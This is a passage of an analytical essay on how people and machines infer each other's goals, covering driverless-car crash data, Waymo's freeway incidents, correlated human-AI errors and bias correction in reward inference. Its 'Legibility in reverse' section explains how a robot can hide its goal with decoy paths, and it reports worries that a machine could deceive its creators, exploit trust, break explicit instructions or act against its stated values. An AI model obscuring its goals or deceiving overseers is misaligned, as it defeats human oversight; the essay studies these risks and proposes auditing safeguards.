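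### Driving behind a car with no driver

People can stop using a coding agent they find hard to predict, but they can't choose which cars they meet on the road. A driver following a driverless car has to anticipate when it will brake, and usually expects it to brake when a person would.

Early crash records seemed to show that drivers were bad at predicting what self-driving cars would do. A 2017 study by Favarò and colleagues found that in most crashes during tests in California, another vehicle had hit the self-driving car from behind, usually when the self-driving car was stopped or barely moving. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) cites research that found self-driving cars more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in autonomous mode than in conventional mode.

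However, a high share of rear-end crashes can also mean that a car has few crashes of other kinds. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one car that hits and one that is hit, so human drivers as a group are in each position equally often. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them. This could be because other drivers often misjudge driverless cars, or because driverless cars rarely run into other vehicles.

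To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know how far the cars drove. Waymo, the largest American operator, publishes its mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas, excluding freeways. Per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. So the lopsided ratio comes mostly from how rarely Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles. These rates are based on only 2 and 13 crashes, and the 40% figure is uncertain enough that the true difference could be close to zero.

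Other drivers may still misjudge the cars to some extent, since crashes from behind fell by only 40%, while crashes of all kinds fell by 68%. But a car can do less to prevent a crash from behind than one in front, so a smaller improvement is unsurprising. Jang looked for signs that abrupt stops were causing rear-end crashes and found none. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, though, the driverless car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. It may have stopped where other drivers didn't expect it to, or detected the other car coming and stopped to avoid it.

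Near misses and awkward moments are better evidence than crashes of how well road users anticipate each other. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) examined how drivers and automated cars negotiate junctions without traffic lights. Drivers may be unsure whether an automated car is giving way, so they hesitate and brake late. Lyft's cars often had to brake hard, which suggests that human drivers were pushing them into giving way. Encounters with Waymo's cars looked much more like encounters between two human drivers, and the study attributes this to a driving style that is more compatible with people's. This counts in favour of human-like driving, although the two companies' cars probably differed in other ways, and Waymo's may have driven like this without inferring other drivers' goals as a person would.

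### Patrol cars and a closed road

In November 2026, Waymo's cars mishandled two situations that most human drivers would have understood. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

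A human driver behind those patrol cars uses inverse planning, probably without noticing, to infer the officers' goal from their actions. Police have no obvious reason to slow down together on a freeway unless they want to keep traffic behind them. The Waymo car behaved as if they were ordinary slow vehicles, so it seems to have failed to infer their goal.

The cause may have been simpler. The car's sensors might not have identified the vehicles as police, or its software might have recognised a traffic break but lacked a suitable rule for it. The public accounts don't establish which, and the remedies would differ. Better sensors or a firm rule against overtaking a police vehicle at a traffic break might have prevented the incident even if the car couldn't infer what the officers wanted. Potter also notes that Waymo had reported more than a dozen earlier incursions into closed work zones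 in June. The regulator said that the company's earlier fixes hadn't solved the problem, so the problem was hard to correct, whatever its cause.

Despite these failures, Waymo's robotaxis have a very good safety record. The company reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Teoh and colleagues independently found a similar reduction of 81% over fewer miles, though about half of the Waymo cars in their crashes were empty and so had nobody inside to injure. A car evidently doesn't need to understand every situation as people do to crash much less often. Some of its advantage probably comes from being unlike human drivers, since the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones.

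The average is less informative about rare situations and about freeways, where Waymo has offered rides only since November 2025 and has twice had to stop offering them. A passenger who has taken a hundred faultless rides might reasonably expect the car to respond correctly behind a line of patrol cars, because a human driver with that record would. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that companies could earn more trust by being open about what their cars can't do. This would help passengers predict the cars' behavior without making the cars more human-like.

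## Arguments about where the advantage ends

If a robot misreads the man's path as a guest would, he can easily correct it, provided he realises how his path looks. But when a person and a machine make the same mistake and neither detects it, their agreement seems to confirm that both are right.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Suppose a person and a machine answer the same two-way questions, such as which of two tables somebody means, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, and they disagree in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. If they recheck every disagreement and settle it correctly, only the 1% remains. If their errors are identical, both are wrong in 10% of cases and they never disagree, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal any of the errors.

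Most real pairs are somewhere in between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = 0.01 + 0.09\rho, \qquad P(\text{disagree}) = 0.18(1-\rho).$$

When the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.5, the user and the machine are both wrong in 5.5% of cases and disagree in 9%. A designer who makes a machine's inferences more human-like, including the typical mistakes, deliberately raises $\rho$. This should make the machine easier to predict, but it also makes the user and the machine worse checks on each other.

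Language models already share at least one mistake with people, who overrate one another's rationality when they interpret behaviour. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's real choices correlated at only 0.48. In a separate task, GPT-4o's inferences about what somebody liked correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences. So if a woman chooses carelessly, the model and a human onlooker will probably both conclude that she wanted what she got.

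Those models are now old, but the Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that somewhat newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4, also overrated people's strategic sophistication in a number-guessing game. The overlap may be shrinking in some areas. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs.

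Asking a model to think differently from people does little to make its errors differ from theirs. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), human and model errors were positively correlated, strongly so in a set of forecasting questions. The researchers tried prompts that told models to correct human errors, to be contrarian or to use different information. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative.

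The 1% figure is also too optimistic for two people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's classic finding that human teams working independently on software make correlated mistakes, and a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which such mistakes come from inputs that are hard for everyone. A machine that learned from different data in a different way might therefore check a person's work better than a second person would.

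*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) agrees that human reviewers are unlikely to catch errors that a machine learned from flawed human supervision, but warns that they may also struggle to spot "alien mistakes", which don't resemble human ones. The arithmetic above assumes that the person works out her own answer before she sees the machine's. If she only reads the machine's answer and looks for faults, she may miss an unfamiliar kind of mistake.

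Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to AI safety. People and models made different enough mistakes that combining their judgements could have helped considerably. But people with AI help corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. On average, the methods the researchers tried for combining judgements did little better than the better of the two alone.

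### Correcting for known biases

A machine could avoid many shared mistakes by working out what a person seems to want, as another person would, and then correcting for known human biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much this correction improves the inference. They simulated people because researchers have no independent record of real people's goals to check the inferred ones against. Each simulated person had a particular bias. Some were short-sighted, some were too optimistic, and others overestimated their control over chance events. A learning algorithm then inferred their goals from their behaviour, using either a model of their actual bias or the usual assumption of "noisy rationality", in which people mostly choose the better action but sometimes slip at random.

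The usual assumption did so badly that the learner would sometimes have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial guess. In one example, a person walks to a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that expects her to plan well concludes that the two rewards are worth about the same to her.

When the learner knew the bias, it could learn *more* from some biased people than from perfectly rational ones. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far ahead merges between the same two cars however much she cares about speed, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her priorities. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake by going off the road, while one who cares less merges normally. There were four possible sets of priorities, so a blind guess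 gives the right one a probability of 25%. After watching the far-sighted driver, the learner still gave it about 25%, and after watching the most short-sighted one, about 50%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.)

The learner often did well even when it knew only the type of bias, not its strength. This is encouraging because the strength presumably varies from person to person. But real people have several biases at once, some of them unidentified. Chan and colleagues concede that a learner needs a precise model to gain more from biased people than from rational ones.

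In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how accurate a learner's model of a person must be for it to infer her goal correctly. They prove that, in the worst case, a model can be as close as you like to her real behaviour and still lead to a badly wrong inference. However, the proof relies on a contrived person who matches the model everywhere except at the exact actions the learner happens to see.

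For better-behaved people they prove a reassuring result. It assumes, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it switch to another. If $\theta^*$ stands for what the person wants and $\tilde\theta$ for what the learner infers, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{real behaviour} \,\|\, \text{model})\big],$$

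where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's behaviour, and $c$ is larger when small changes in goals show up more clearly in actions. Halving the model's error halves the ceiling on the squared error in the inferred goal. The inferred goal itself can still get worse under that ceiling, as in Milli and Dragan's example of a model that predicts better and infers worse.

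Hong and colleagues also used recordings of ten people steering a spacecraft to a landing pad in a game. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer where the pad was, and its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players shifted from near-perfect pilots towards how they really flew.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, applied the idea to language models. Developers often train these models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually assume that every choice is equally reliable. Horter and colleagues had a second language model, the judge, estimate the probability $D$ that each choice reflected a known bias. They then set the rationality parameter $\beta$ separately for each choice:

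$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - D)}}.$$

Here $t$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. If $k = 10$ and $t = 0.5$, a choice that is 90% likely to be biased gets a $\beta$ of 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing from it. A choice that is 10% likely to be biased gets a $\beta$ of 0.98.

Three quarters of the training choices favoured the biased answer. A model trained with this correction answered 67.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training on the same choices without the correction. But Horter and colleagues built the biased choices from test questions, so the method still needs to be tested on feedback from real people.

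The method worked only when the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge spotted more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds where it was close to guessing, accuracy rose by at most one point. Correction can therefore fix mistakes that somebody has identified, but not mistakes that the user, the designer and the judge all share.

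Somebody also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This is easy to defend for errors of logic but harder for short-sightedness, because a woman who chooses cake now over better health later may be choosing what she prefers.

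Errors can also come from sources other than biases. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines robots that are wrong about which options a person had. If a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has sold out of everything else, a robot that thinks the shelves were full will conclude that the shopper loves peanuts. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider people who are still learning the task. They prove that a machine can reliably infer these people's goals under some conditions, but that no guarantee is possible under others.

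Correcting a robot's human-like mistakes makes it less predictable, because it departs from what people expect whenever the correction changes its answer. But the robot has also worked out how a person would read the situation, so it could mention the difference: "You went through the hall, but the back door sticks, so I'm taking these to the garden." People would then see a disagreement that they wouldn't see if the robot shared their mistake. It would be worth testing whether people find such a robot as easy to work with as one that shares their mistakes.

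### A known goal and an unknown plan

Even if the man knows which table the robot is heading for, he may not know how it will get there. Inverse planning works because people expect efficient behaviour, but an observer can judge efficiency only among the plans she can think of. Suppose the robot decides that the quickest way to move twelve plates is to fetch a trolley from the garage. Its goal is right and its plan is good, but to anyone in the hall it seems to be abandoning the job, because the plates are still in the kitchen. The better a machine is at planning, the more often this will happen, and its user would have forbidden some of the plans if she had thought of them.

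Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, compare the problem to a chief executive asking an employee to help increase profits. She hopes the employee won't get her fired and replaced by someone more effective, or hack a competitor's bank account, but she can't list every such action. The employee has to infer the limits from the social context. Critch and Krueger describe this as a balance between literal obedience and independent judgement.

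The comparison also suggests a reply. The executive cares about how her goal is achieved, so a machine that infers goals the way a sensible colleague does should infer many of these limits too. This may give human-like inference an advantage over a method that correctly infers only the main goal.

An AI may understand the limits people set and still break them. Developers complained more often about coding agents that broke explicit instructions than about agents that misread what they wanted. A model's stated values can also be a poor guide to its conduct. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used those estimates to predict their choices in games with money at stake. In every game, the models' choices earned them more than their stated preferences predicted. In a game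 about contributing to a common pool, the answers of two models, Muse and Qwen, implied a fairly balanced split, but their choices left them with high payoffs and their partners with low ones.

Legible action helps with part of this, because a user who sees early that a robot is heading for the wrong goal can stop it. But the legibility score measures only how confidently an observer would identify the goal, so a plan that breaks three plates on the way can score as well as one that breaks none. The user has to watch the steps to object to how the robot reaches the goal. Watching takes attention, and agents can take many steps.

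*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the work. Systems with nearly equal accuracy can also need quite different amounts of supervision. In another comparison the paper cites, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

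Limits on how an AI may pursue a goal don't require constant monitoring. A list of forbidden actions covers only what somebody thought to forbid, which is a serious weakness against a planner that finds unexpected means. A list of permitted actions is safer but more restrictive. For example, a robot that may only enter the kitchen, the hall and the two dining areas can't use a trolley in a way nobody expected, but it also can't use one when that would help. Critch and Krueger also point to more general rules of thumb, such as keeping side effects small and not taking any objective to extremes.

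Some limits can't be applied without inference. An article in Time describes a robot with a rule that lets it refuse an instruction if carrying it out could cause harm. To apply even this simple rule, the robot has to foresee the consequences of an action and consider what the person giving the instruction intends. But a separate program can check a short list of clear limits, such as never spending money without approval, so those limits hold even if the planner has misunderstood the goal or isn't pursuing it.

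### Legibility in reverse

A robot that can work out which movement will reveal its goal can also work out which will hide it. The legibility score averages the probability that an observer gives to the true goal $G^*$. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* defines illegibility by averaging the rest of the probability instead:

$$\text{illegibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int \big(1 - P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\big) f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt} = 1 - \text{legibility}(\xi).$$

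The observer model stays the same, and only the objective changes. In the example with two cups, when the robot's hand swings out to the right, the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 0.65. If the robot's goal is the left-hand cup, the observer has given the true goal a probability of 0.35.

A robot can make an observer less confident about its real goal either by making a decoy goal look likely and turning towards the real one late, or by keeping all the possible goals about equally likely. Staying out of sight is an efficient way to do the second. Hiding a goal is sometimes justified, since a guard robot shouldn't reveal its next stop to a burglar.

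In simulated scenes, a robot tried to be legible to friendly observers and illegible to hostile ones. With one hostile observer, a decoy path cut the legibility score from 0.440 to 0.266. When a friendly and a hostile observer watched areas that overlapped only partly, the robot could stay entirely out of the hostile observer's view while raising the friendly observer's score from 0.438 to 0.540.

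When the friendly observer's area lay entirely inside a mildly hostile observer's area, the friendly observer's score fell from 0.431 to 0.390, because the robot couldn't mislead the hostile observer without partly misleading the friendly one. If this holds for people, it will be harder for a robot to deceive one person when others in the room can see it and know where it should be going.

All the observers were copies of the simple inverse-planning model, so these scores don't measure how often real people would fall for a decoy. The paper notes that an observer who sees the same trick repeatedly may learn to recognise it. But Yu and colleagues found that a crude model of observers was enough to make an agent's goal clearer to people, and one may well be enough to obscure it too.

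Critch and Krueger have a broader worry about machines that infer what people *believe*. They call this research "dual use" and begin with an example of a good use. A doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who her intern knows is allergic to it. If the intern assumed that the doctor's beliefs were correct, he would have to conclude that she wanted to harm the patient or that the allergy had gone. It makes more sense to infer that she doesn't know about the allergy, and to ask her. A machine that doesn't allow for false beliefs will often mistake people's errors for their wishes.

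Critch and Krueger see two main dangers. First, a machine able to infer people's beliefs in a usable form could rapidly acquire much of human knowledge, removing one of the main barriers to AI too powerful for humanity to stop. Language models have since absorbed a large part of what people have written, so that barrier is already lower than it was in 2020. Second, a machine with a detailed enough model of a person could deceive her by working out what she would have to see or hear to adopt a given belief. Even a machine that could fool only a few people might trick its creators into releasing it too early. Critch and Krueger add that a machine could satisfy people's short-term preferences to gain their trust, and later exploit it. They present these as possibilities to guard against, not as forecasts.

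Leaving out the observer model would sacrifice the best results on readable motion, which depended on having one. It also wouldn't prevent every misunderstanding. People suspected the tea-making robot of trying to deceive them even though its motion didn't take them into account at all. A more promising safeguard is to use the same mathematics to check the robot's behaviour. An auditor who knows the robot's assigned goal can calculate how likely an observer would think that goal is at each moment, and investigate any long stretch where the probability is low. The auditor should use a separate observer model, preferably one that researchers have tested on people, so that the robot can't pass by exploiting flaws in its own. This check suits movement towards a few known goals, but it would work much less well for conversation, where a machine might encourage too many different beliefs to list.

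### Cheaper ways to be predictable

People can also predict a machine because it follows a rule, does what they tell it or shows them what it has inferred. A designer considering human-like inference should compare its drawbacks with those of these simpler methods.

Better inference is most useful when questions take up a lot of the person's time and mistakes are quick to undo. Suppose the man needs five seconds to answer "Dining room or garden?", and a wrong guess delays him by two minutes while the robot brings the plates back. Guessing is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 5/120, or about 4%, so a robot that is 88% sure should ask. But if the man is busy with a hot pan and the interruption sets him back 20 seconds, the threshold rises to about 17%, and the same robot should guess.

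Once a person has learned a fixed rule, it takes no further effort to work with. Problems arise when the rule doesn't suit the occasion, or when there are too many rules to remember. Doing exactly as told is another simple policy. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that when a robot's model of people is wrong, it can sometimes do better by deferring to them than by acting on its own inference about what they want. People then have to give complete instructions. A literal learner is a compromise, because it still infers goals but copes better than a pragmatic learner when people don't teach in the way the pragmatic learner expects.

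*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious alternative for office work, a lasting record of a worker's goals that she and the AI could both read and edit. Each entry would describe the goal, why it matters, how to achieve it, who is responsible, who else is involved, and when and where the work happens. With this record, an assistant asked to summarise a report could tell whether she was preparing for a meeting or drafting a proposal. The system would show any goal it inferred from her documents and messages as a candidate until she endorsed it.

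The proposal still involves inference, because people can't write down everything they want. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. A system could remind them by suggesting candidate objectives. Its inferences needn't be human-like, because the worker can see them without having to predict them, but they must be correct often enough that she isn't constantly fixing them.

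Such a record would take work to maintain, because goals go out of date and asking people to approve every change would be a burden. The system also has to infer what somebody wants next from documents and messages about what she has already done. A manager could use the record to monitor her, so Molinaro and colleagues want limits on who can see which goals. They also stress that representing a goal isn't the same as acting on it, so the record wouldn't ensure that the machine acts on the goals it infers. They describe a design and its rationale, but haven't yet tested whether it makes an assistant easier to predict.

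Poor inference may also create extra work for people before anything goes wrong. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people gave AI systems more detailed and prescriptive instructions than they gave human colleagues, because they expected the AI to have weaker judgement and to be worse at inferring what they meant. If an AI system reliably understood short requests, and people came to trust that it did, they could stop writing such detailed instructions.

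A simpler form of editable goals covers a single task. *Distill* (2026) describes an interface that shows people the actions a robot would take and lets them click on the ones that matter for their goal. In a hospital scenario, a user might care that the patient gets ibuprofen and the doctor gets an X-ray file, but not which delivery comes first. The interface lets her correct the robot's understanding of what she wants before it moves.

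Showing people more information about an agent's work doesn't always help them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An inferred goal shown on a screen may also seem right to a user who has made the same mistake as the AI.

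None of these alternatives would help much in a brief encounter. A visitor who meets a delivery robot in a hospital corridor doesn't have time to learn its rules and can't see its list of goals. When she steps aside, she can rely only on her ordinary expectations about how others will interpret her. A simple rule, such as stopping whenever a person is within two metres, might still work well enough for her, but the robot would hardly move in a busy corridor.
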